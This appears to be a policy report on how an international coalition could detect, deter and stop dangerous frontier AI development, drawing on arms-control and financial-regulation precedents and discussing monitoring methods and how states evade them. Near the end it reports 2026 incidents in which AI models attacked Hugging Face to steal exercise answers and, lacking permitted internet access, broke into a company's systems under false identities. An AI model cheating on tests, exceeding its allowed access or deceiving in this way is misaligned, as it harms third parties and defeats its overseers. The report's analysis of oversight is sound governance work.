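The treaty still has 162 members, but the five states that left were among those giving up the most under the ban. Many of the remaining members give up little because no hostile army stands on their border. Casualties are also rising. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025, with the largest number in Myanmar, which never joined the treaty.

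### A ban without the owners

Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons hoped to repeat the landmine campaign's success with a much more important weapon. The treaty, which bans making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, was finished in 2017 and came into force in 2021 after 50 ratifications. It now has 75 members and 26 further signatories, together more than half the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

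None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, and neither have most of the countries that American weapons protect. Canada, which led the landmine campaign, opposes it, as do Japan and South Korea, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*. The Netherlands took part in the 2017 negotiations and cast the only vote against the text.

Members of the nuclear weapons ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In a joint declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other state to join, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear tests and attacks but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim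 aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

Supporters argue that stigma takes time, and some pension funds and banks now refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. Still, the world has more than 12,000 warheads, and the total is likely to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. Stigma seems to have worked better on landmines because governments could imagine fighting without them, whereas governments with nuclear weapons think their survival may depend on keeping them.

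### Forty-four names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty failed in the opposite way, by requiring too many important states to join. Negotiators in Geneva worked by consensus, so India could block the text, and did so in August 1996. Other governments took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority that September.

The treaty cannot come into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, these were the states with nuclear research or power reactors at the time. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing permanently while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test, so the treaty used a list of countries with reactors, which included those three without appearing to single them out. India resented the pressure and cited the rule among its reasons for refusing to sign.

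Thirty years later, the treaty still lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 states. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty has 179 ratifications in all, counting Tonga's in August, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

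Requiring every country on a long list to ratify is demanding even when each is likely to do so. If each of the 44 had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 per cent. In practice their decisions are not independent, since Pakistan is waiting for India and several others point to the United States. A two-thirds rule would have required 30 of the 44, and 35 have ratified, so the treaty would be in force, but without the states whose tests matter most.

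The treaty has still accomplished a good deal. Only North Korea has carried out a confirmed nuclear test explosion since 1998. The organisation that would administer the treaty already runs a network of over 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty comes into force, so inspectors have no right to visit Russia and China to check President Trump's accusations of secret tests, which both countries deny.

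| Treaty | Rule for coming into force | Time from agreed text to force | Penalty for outsiders | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 parties with two-thirds of consumption | 15 months | Trade restrictions | None |
| Landmine treaty | Any 40 states | 17 months | Stigma | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Any 50 states | 42 months | Stigma | All nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies |
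| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | None | Nine of the 44 |

### Starting without the United States or China

The Toronto Group included the United States. Without the Americans, it would have consisted of Canada, Switzerland and three Nordic countries, which used only a small share of the world's CFCs. They could not have met the two-thirds rule, and a trade ban by them would have threatened few exporters. An AI coalition of middle powers would resemble that smaller group, so the ozone treaties are a poor precedent for it. They are a good precedent for a coalition that starts with one of the two AI superpowers and hopes to win over the other.

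Copying the protocol's entry rule would not help. If an AI treaty required its members to host two-thirds of the world's AI compute, it would take effect if and only if the United States joined, because the United States hosts 72 per cent. A founding group without the Americans could base the threshold on production instead, for example two-thirds of the world's output of high-bandwidth memory and of leading AI chips. South Korea and Taiwan could probably meet that condition together, if they were willing to risk their relations with Washington.

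The landmine treaty suggests that middle powers could write rules for AI in little more than a year if nobody had a veto. Such rules might influence the superpowers where they have little to lose, such as on keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They would probably have much less effect on the training of frontier models, which both superpowers prize. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty are also a warning, because a military crisis in East Asia could drive an AI coalition's most exposed members, South Korea and Taiwan, to do whatever the United States asked. Their factories would give the coalition most of its leverage.

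If middle powers wrote a strict ban first and hoped that the superpowers would join later, the result would most likely resemble the nuclear ban treaty. Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all appear in plans for a middle-power coalition, but they have stayed out of the nuclear ban because they rely on American protection. They do not yet depend as heavily on American frontier AI, but they may well do so once their armed forces are built around it. A coalition that wants these countries should therefore recruit them soon.

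The test-ban treaty is a warning against requiring both the United States and China to join before the coalition's treaty can take effect, because each could wait indefinitely for the other. If the founders had no choice but to require both, they could at least start monitoring before their treaty took effect, as the test-ban organisation has done. They should also let inspections begin early among the states that have ratified.

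### Stand-ins for substitutes and trade measures

A substitute for dangerous AI would have to give companies something else to sell. One candidate is specialised AI, such as systems that design drugs or forecast the weather and can do little else. Another is a general model that is safer but performs slightly worse. If governments announced a date for closing the market to unsafe general models, investors would have a reason to fund both, as chemical companies funded substitutes after the Montreal Protocol. A company already ahead in safety might then support the rule for the same reason DuPont did.

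This would probably work better on companies than on governments. A new refrigerant only had to keep food cold, but a government that wants the most powerful AI to stay ahead of a rival will not accept a weaker substitute, however useful it is in hospitals. Specialised systems can also be dangerous, since one that finds software flaws could help attackers. The experience with hydrofluorocarbons is a reason to give the coalition authority over substitutes from the beginning.

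The Montreal Protocol on ozone gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. An AI coalition could not easily do the same, because a single developer exempt from an AI limit for ten years could cause a catastrophe. The coalition could give poorer countries more time to set up regulators and file reports, and a fund could pay for the regulators, but the limit on dangerous training would have to apply to everyone at the same time.

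The closest equivalent to the ban on selling CFCs to outsiders is a ban on selling them advanced chips. An AI coalition with the right members would have an advantage here, because very few countries can make these chips, whereas many could make CFCs. The equivalent of the ban on imported refrigerators is a refusal to buy AI services from uncertified developers. The founders would be in a weaker position here. If European companies depend on American models, cutting off access to those models could hurt Europe more than the United States. The measure would have more force if the coalition included the United States or if its members had acceptable models of their own.

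Members of the Montreal Protocol also considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They dropped the idea as unworkable in 1993 because customs officers could not tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board. An AI coalition would have the same problem with almost everything its members import. A car designed with the help of a forbidden model looks like any other car, so a country outside the coalition could keep most of the economic benefit of its AI and lose only sales of the AI itself.

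Exempting outsiders that follow the rules would be as useful for AI as it was for ozone, especially for Taiwan, but members would find it harder to verify compliance. In 2018 scientists reported more of one banned CFC in the air than there should have been. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, where the authorities cracked down and emissions fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so an outsider that wanted the exemption would have to let the coalition's inspectors into its data centres.

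## Giving the coalition power to act

Rules and inspectors achieve little unless members have agreed what happens when somebody breaks the rules. A coalition has to settle how it learns of a breach, who decides on the response, what responses are allowed, and who restrains the coalition. Three existing bodies handle these questions differently. The IAEA inspects and reports, and leaves punishment to the UN Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees a treaty in force since 1997, can send inspectors at short notice to any site in a member state. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty, but it reviews countries' laws and publishes lists of countries whose laws fall short.

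### How the coalition learns of a breach

Until 1991 the IAEA's inspectors mostly checked nuclear material that states had declared. They visited Iraq's main research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and reported nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site. After the Gulf War the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and with a defector's help they uncovered most of the programme within months. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared activity, and more than 140 states have accepted them. The agency still has no spies of its own, and it relied on intelligence from other governments when investigating Iran and North Korea.

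AI inspectors would have to look for what states hide as well as check what they declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that could serve both purposes. Inspectors could use security features inside the chips to log their computations. They could attach devices to the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the declared work. They could measure a data centre's power use and rerun samples of the declared training on computers they trust, to see whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done. The other three methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

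Only the methods that rely on people are ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress, and some chips may be too insecure to keep. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites a 2024 estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable state were two to five years away. A year later, MIRI knew of no significant progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want to build a "pause button" into the supply of compute, also concede that some of their hardware mechanisms are not ready to deploy.

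*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a treaty inspectorate and a domestic regulator need substantially different things from hardware. A regulator can search a company's premises and prosecute its managers, but an international inspector may face a government that owns the building, employs the staff and has had months to tamper with the chips.

Whether whistleblowing exposes a forbidden project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each of them has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent when 200 people know, but only 18 per cent when 20 know. Whistleblowing is therefore a much better defence against large projects than against small ones, which are also the hardest to see from outside.

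MIRI's draft suggests how small a project the coalition might have to detect. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of existing models that used more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Members would register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored site within 120 days. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and broken chips would count as working until somebody certified their destruction.

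| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | MIRI's target for registering such clusters | How hard they are to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

The schedule leaves almost no margin, because at most sizes the coalition would find a cluster at about the time the cluster could finish a forbidden run. Real projects would probably take longer, since MIRI assumes that chips run about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier table of thresholds. But Baker and colleagues designed their six methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. On MIRI's assumptions, even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about ten times as many operations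 as the draft allows. Nobody has shown that the methods would work on projects near the limit.

The task would also get harder every year. At the rate of progress assumed earlier, the coalition would have to lower its registration limit from 16 chips to about two within two years to keep the same protection. In response, MIRI proposes the limits on research mentioned earlier, which inspectors would check by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so this is more plausible than it sounds, but a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers could still escape notice.

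It is also easier for inspectors to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is misusing an old one. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent training. But a finished model could still run over slow cables, whether it is designing a medicine or its own successor. A coalition that waits until models are already dangerous will therefore need far more intrusive inspections than one that starts earlier.

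The right to inspect a suspicious site is useful only if governments are willing to use it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice and must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, although the United States has repeatedly accused other members of cheating. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources and might face a demand for an inspection in return. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent.

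A coalition could reduce this reluctance by making short-notice visits routine. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, gave each side up to 18 inspections a year, which it could use without accusing the other of anything. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but only when there is credible information about dangerous activity. The draft would be better if it let members use at least some of the 20 without giving a reason.

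### Who decides

The IAEA can find a state in breach by a majority vote of its board, but it then has to turn to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two North Korean sites that it suspected held evidence of undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and the board reported it to the Council in April. The Council only called on North Korea to cooperate. An American deal froze the plutonium programme in 1994 but collapsed eight years later, and the board reported North Korea again in February 2003. The Council imposed nuclear sanctions in October 2006, 44 months after that second report and five days after North Korea tested a bomb.

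Iran's case also took years. An exile group exposed the country's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the board spent more than three years on diplomacy before reporting Iran to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December. It had acted much faster on Iraq in 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war and had no protector among the permanent members.

A coalition can avoid some of this delay by changing what happens when members disagree. A challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the old UN sanctions would likewise return 30 days after a party complained of a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help to restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback"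 in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that a voting rule designed to get round a veto cannot make a great power comply.

MIRI's draft, by contrast, would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council. The Council could later admit others and would make all its decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections, track chips and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either country could veto any of the body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve in writing each permitted training run above 10²² operations.

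A serious flaw in this arrangement is that challenge inspections need the Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. MIRI borrowed challenge inspections from the chemical weapons treaty but left out the OPCW's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, which stops a suspect from blocking it. It relies instead on both countries' intelligence services, which would keep watching each other and would receive everything the Technical Body learned. That may be the most that Washington and Beijing would accept, but the OPCW's rule would be safer.

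*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to avoid most collective decisions about punishment. Each member would have to write bans on AI trade with uncertified states into its own law to keep its certificate from the International AI Organization described earlier. The bans would then apply by default, so governments would need political will to lift them rather than to impose them.

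The drawback is that the system could collapse if a state with a large market left. Its former partners would have to ban AI trade with it or lose their own certificates, and some would probably demand an exemption instead. Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few key markets might set off a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement.

### What the coalition may do

FATF shows how much pressure a coalition can exert without sanctions or force. Its 40 members write standards for more than 200 countries and territories. Assessors from other countries review each country's laws and judge whether they work in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list", and the worst go on a blacklist, which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The grey list carries no formal penalty. Most of the pressure comes from banks, which check payments from listed countries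 more carefully or stop handling them.

The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF study that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. An earlier study of bank payments by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect, a fall of up to 7 to 10 per cent in the number of payments a listed country received. These figures are uncertain because it is difficult to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the problems that put a country on it. But governments clearly want to get off the list. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries brought their laws on terrorist financing up to standard faster than others did.

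Listing seems to change laws more than it reduces crime. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but most countries were still not enforcing them effectively. Ronald Pol, a critic of the system, estimates that the system takes less than 0.1 per cent of criminals' money. An AI coalition that certified regulators could have the same problem, because most countries could have good laws and one of them could still have a dangerous model.

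Countries also complain that the lists are unfair. A 2016 review gave the United States a failing grade for letting criminals hide behind anonymous companies, but FATF has never listed it. Russia was on the first blacklist from 2000 to 2002 and came off after passing a law against money laundering. Ukraine has asked FATF to blacklist Russia again since the 2022 invasion, but FATF decides by consensus and has only suspended Russia's membership. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list, and in 2021 India's foreign minister boasted that his government had helped keep it there. Banks also cut off charities and migrants sending money home to poor countries. FATF has listed some of its own members, including Iceland and Turkey, and in 2024 it decided to concentrate on richer countries. But it has never listed the United States or China, so an AI coalition that copied it might have little hold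 over the two states that matter most.

Trager and colleagues' scheme would back the list with trade bans. Members would not export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified states, or import goods that relied on those states' AI. Similarly, in aviation, a UN agency audits national regulators, and the United States can bar airlines from countries whose regulators don't meet the agency's standards. Under the scheme, national regulators would license any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organization could monitor companies directly for states too small to do it themselves.

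Customs officers would struggle to enforce the ban on goods, as they did with circuit boards, so the ban on chips would be stronger. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, where Trager and colleagues expect the dangers to appear first. They hope that civilian rules will provide practice for military ones. But a government could avoid the rules by giving its most dangerous project to the army.

The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, but Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. When the US introduced broad controls on sales to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed the H800, a chip just weak enough to remain legal. The US banned that chip a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought many of them. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for about two months to train V3, which took about three times as many operations as MIRI's draft would allow. Companies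 have also got around the controls by smuggling chips and by renting them abroad. The controls have still slowed China down, but they do nothing about chips that have already arrived.

More precise export controls might be harder to evade and cost exporters less. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how a buyer used its chips, the United States could sell to countries it now refuses. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that stop working unless the owner regularly renews a licence, which would give the coalition power over chips it had already sold. But a state outside the coalition would prefer chips without a licence requirement for as long as anyone sold them.

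MIRI's draft allows the harshest responses. If one member suspects another of a violation, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the offender give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hackers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. Protective Actions may target non-members as well as members. They must be proportionate, minimise harm to civilians and stop once the danger has passed.

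The draft also makes it very hard to leave. A member has to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the reactor it needed for its bomb, and MIRI wants to prevent an AI equivalent. The countries with the most chips would have the most to lose under this rule, so they might refuse to join.

### A suspected training run outside the coalition

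In a hypothetical test of these designs, a state outside the coalition buys 2,000 H100-equivalents through intermediaries, installs them in a disused textile mill and starts a training run of 10²⁵ operations. At the speed MIRI assumes, the run passes the limit in MIRI's draft on day 6 and ends on day 58. The chips draw about 1.4 megawatts, which is too little to attract attention. MIRI expects power monitoring to help only with clusters about five times as large. On day 20 a technician tells a member's embassy about the project, which leaves the coalition 38 days to stop the run.

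| Design | Next step | Likely delay | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | UN sanctions | 11 to 44 months, going by Iran and North Korea | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Challenge inspection | About 5 days for a member | An outsider, by refusing entry |
| FATF | Public listing | A year or more | Any FATF member |
| Certification | Action against the country that let the chips through | Months | The organization's board |
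| Chip export restrictions | Tighter controls on intermediaries | Weeks to impose, a year or more to have an effect | The exporting governments |
| MIRI's draft | Joint sanctions | Weeks or months | The United States or China |
| MIRI's draft | Military action by one member | Days | Nobody |

The UN could not act in time even if the training run were much slower. DeepSeek's chips worked at about a third of the speed MIRI assumes, and at that rate the run would take nearly six months. The UN took almost 11 months to impose sanctions on Iran after the IAEA board reported it to the Security Council. Several of the council's permanent members might also have reasons to protect the suspect.

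The chemical weapons model would be fast enough if the suspect were a member, although the owner could delete a lot of evidence in five days. A non-member has no duty to admit inspectors. FATF can list countries that never joined it, but it normally gives a country a year to improve after a bad review. The threat of listing would be more useful earlier, if it persuaded the government to regulate its data centres before anyone bought the chips.

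Certification works badly here because the coalition has already used its punishment. Without a certificate, the suspect is already cut off from the coalition's chips and AI trade, so it has nothing more to lose by finishing the run. Members could punish the country that let the chips through, which might prevent the next project but would not stop this one. They would do better to keep a punishment in reserve. For example, they could leave the suspect's banks connected to theirs and agree in advance to cut them off within 48 hours if the suspect refused an inspection.

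MIRI's draft would be the most likely to stop the run, but it makes force dangerously easier to use than sanctions. Joint sanctions need the agreement of both the United States and China, whereas any member with "credible evidence" may take military action on its own, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. With 38 days left and one of the two countries reluctant to act, the other would be tempted to go straight to force. The draft makes force a last resort except in emergencies, and a member that feared for its survival would surely consider this an emergency.

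A better procedure would put an automatic step between suspicion and force. On day 21, for example, the coalition could give the suspect 72 hours to admit inspectors, while promising to protect its military and commercial secrets. If the suspect refused, the coalition would cut off its banks without a further vote. If it still refused after a week, members would vote on whether to go further, which would require a large majority. The vote would take place by about day 31, with almost four weeks left. But the procedure would fail if the tip came on day 50, so early detection would still matter more than any voting rule.

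All of these designs would be much weaker against a great power. The United States and China can veto UN sanctions, and both can withstand a good deal of economic pressure. If either were the suspect, the coalition could realistically only publish the evidence, restrict trade and hope to change that government's mind.

### Who restrains the coalition

Stopping a training run in a country outside the coalition could start a war. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, members would promise not to treat a Protective Action that follows its rules as aggression, but a non-member would have made no such promise and might retaliate. If it had nuclear weapons, few members would want to take that risk.

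The evidence would also be uncertain. Suppose that one in every 20 suspicious data centres contains a forbidden project, and that intelligence services flag 90 per cent of the real projects but also 10 per cent of the innocent sites. Only 32 per cent of flagged sites would contain a forbidden project, so about two in three attacks would hit a site without one. If members also required a second, independent check that was equally accurate, that share would rise to 81 per cent. About one in five attacks would still be a mistake, which is a good reason to offer an inspection first.

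Even an accurate attack might not work for long. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor before it started operating. Iraq then expanded its nuclear programme and hid it much better, which is partly why inspectors missed it. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, so inspectors lost sight of much of what remained. An attack on a data centre would have a further weakness, because the owner could copy a partly trained model to another country in a few hours.

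The strongest members might also use the coalition for their own purposes. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection teams in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In March 2003 the IAEA's director reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States invaded that month, partly on the grounds that Iraq had done so. An honest inspectorate could not stop a superpower that had already decided on war, but it could deny that superpower a credible justification, which mattered to the many governments that refused to take part.

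MIRI's draft would do little to prevent such abuse. The Technical Body would have to give the United States and China everything it learned, including what inspectors saw in other members' data centres. The Council could reprimand a member for an unjustified attack, but only by consensus, so the United States could block a reprimand for its own attack. Smaller members would bear most of the risk of exposure and have no vote. Trager and colleagues offer a better model for the governing board, with seats for states that lead in frontier AI, states that have none, technical experts and civil society.

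The most serious objection is that the coalition would concentrate power. It would know the location of nearly all the world's AI chips, decide who could use them and monitor researchers. MIRI admits that an authoritarian government could misuse these tools, but argues that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight.

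That comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence to be controllable. But MIRI expects the first one to kill everybody, so its owners would never get to use that power. The better defence of MIRI's plan is that extinction is worse than the risk of tyranny. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction still have good reason to worry about tyranny, and the coalition will need the support of many of them. It therefore needs safeguards, even if its founders think the danger of extinction justifies almost anything.

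Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing, leaving ordinary users and small laboratories alone, and would choose methods that protect confidential information. Some chip controls can enforce rules as well as monitor compliance, for example by switching chips off remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such enforcement. The coalition could keep to these limits more easily if it did not also have to control research, which would require it to watch people as well as machines.

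MSADS, the European-led plan described earlier, would guard against misuse by separating the power to switch off the pooled data centres from the organisation that ran them. Any six of the twenty members could switch them off, so a group that wanted to use the chips to dominate the others would need to keep at least fifteen members on its side.

The switch would have to work even if the host country sent soldiers to seize the site. MIRI mentions options such as kill switches that each side installs in the other's clusters, or chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Six members could also use the switch for blackmail, by threatening to stop everyone's AI services unless they got a trade deal. The coalition could limit this risk by making each shutdown expire after a month unless the same members voted to renew it, and by publishing the names of those who voted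 for it.

The MSADS switch would restrain only the use of the coalition's own chips, so it would not stop a majority from bombing an outsider or ruining its economy. Letting a minority block any decision would bring back deadlock, because six members friendly to a suspect could then block an inspection. The rules should therefore let a minority start an inspection or switch off the coalition's chips, but require a large majority to start a war. A coalition of twenty might let any three members demand an inspection and any six shut down the chips, but require sixteen to approve an attack. The United States and China would probably reject the last rule, since both would want to keep the right to act alone. They might accept it for attacks in the coalition's name, which would at least make it clear when a superpower was acting only for itself.

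## How far the groupings of 2023 to 2026 meet the conditions

None of the groupings that governments and companies had formed by December 2026 passes the four-part test, which the table applies to nine of them. A "yes" in the last column means less than it seems to, because losing a member hardly affects an arrangement that does very little.

| Grouping | Can detect dangerous development anywhere | Can stop or delay it | Has an agreed trigger | Would survive any single exit |
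|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–26 | No | No | No, only a promise to set thresholds | Yes, with little to lose |
| Network of state testing institutes | Partly: models that developers hand over | No | No | Doubtful without the United States |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | No | No | Proposed | Yes, with little to lose |
| UN Security Council | No | In law, subject to five vetoes | No | No, since any of the five can block it |
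| Paris declaration of November 2026 | Partly: what signatories report | Only signatories' own models | No | Yes, with little to lose |
| US-China incident channel | Partly: what each side reports | No | None made public | No |
| US-led supply-chain pact | No | It has the means, but another purpose | No | Not without the United States |
| China's proposed AI organisation | No | No | No | Not without China |
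| White House accord with six companies | At most, inside the six | At most, inside the six | At most, for the six | Not without the White House |

### Summits and a testing network

The AI safety summits began well. In November 2023, all 28 countries at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to say in advance which risks would make them stop developing a model. Governments promised to work out shared thresholds for such risks but still have not done so.

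After that, more countries signed, but the declarations became weaker. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, while Britain thought it was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* argues that the meeting replaced Bletchley's caution with boosterism. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, drew official delegations from more than 80 countries. Its declaration had seven pillars, called "chakras", but imposed no constraints, according to *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* by CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which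 is one of the organisations behind the red lines call.

Barrett's model of treaties would predict this, since countries can easily sign a text that requires little of them. But the hosts' interests probably mattered too. France announced more than €109 billion of investment around the time of its summit, and a government trying to attract investors has little reason to focus the event on catastrophic risks.

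The testing institutes have done more practical work. Ten members founded their network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They compare methods and run joint tests, partly to check whether different institutes get the same results for the same model. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the United States had already done with its own institute.

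The network is rated "partly" because its members sometimes examine models before public release. But they see only what developers choose to show them, and China is not a member. Most of the models worth testing are American, so the network would lose much of its purpose if the United States withdrew.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The groupings of autumn 2026 formed when they did because of accidents a few months earlier. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes these accidents in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Le Grand Continent, 2026). OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which should have had no internet access, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to send out malicious code under false identities.

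Barrot concludes that promises were not enough, since both companies had already promised to secure their models better. He also thinks it would be naive to assume that governments know about every such incident.

These accidents were the kind of shock that should help a coalition form, but they did little harm, which makes them easy to dismiss. France had hosted an AI summit the year before, so the accidents probably led governments that already wanted to act to move faster, as several of the nuclear shocks did.

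The first joint text came 70 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The nuclear groups all took longer, but the comparison makes the AI text look better than it is, because that text imposes no obligations. The convention that followed Chernobyl, which created a duty, took five months.

### The Norwegian-Finnish Call

That first text was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. It cites the recent break-ins but names no company. It makes three demands:

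1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

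The first demand asks companies for mandatory testing, but only a government can make testing mandatory for all of them. The Call does not commit its signatories to pass a law requiring it. Testing before release would also not have prevented the accident that prompted the Call, because OpenAI was still testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face.

The proposed institution would come closer to meeting the first and third conditions than anything else governments have endorsed, since it would combine verification with thresholds that trigger a meeting. But the record so far suggests that the meeting might not happen quickly. The Security Council discussed the July attack 72 days after it ended, which is longer than the 58 days the hypothetical training run in the textile mill took from start to finish.

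Counts of the signatories differ. The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September names leaders or ministers from 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries in the version the Dutch government released the next day. The extra country may have signed late, or the count may include Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed. The Finnish list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

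Who did not sign matters more than the exact number of signatories. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign. Neither did France, although it convened the Security Council on the same subject two days later (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). Of the five states a coalition would need, only the Netherlands signed.

### The Security Council

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on the 23rd, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Tech leaders to UN*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

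Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that no member could contain the threat alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions by themselves.

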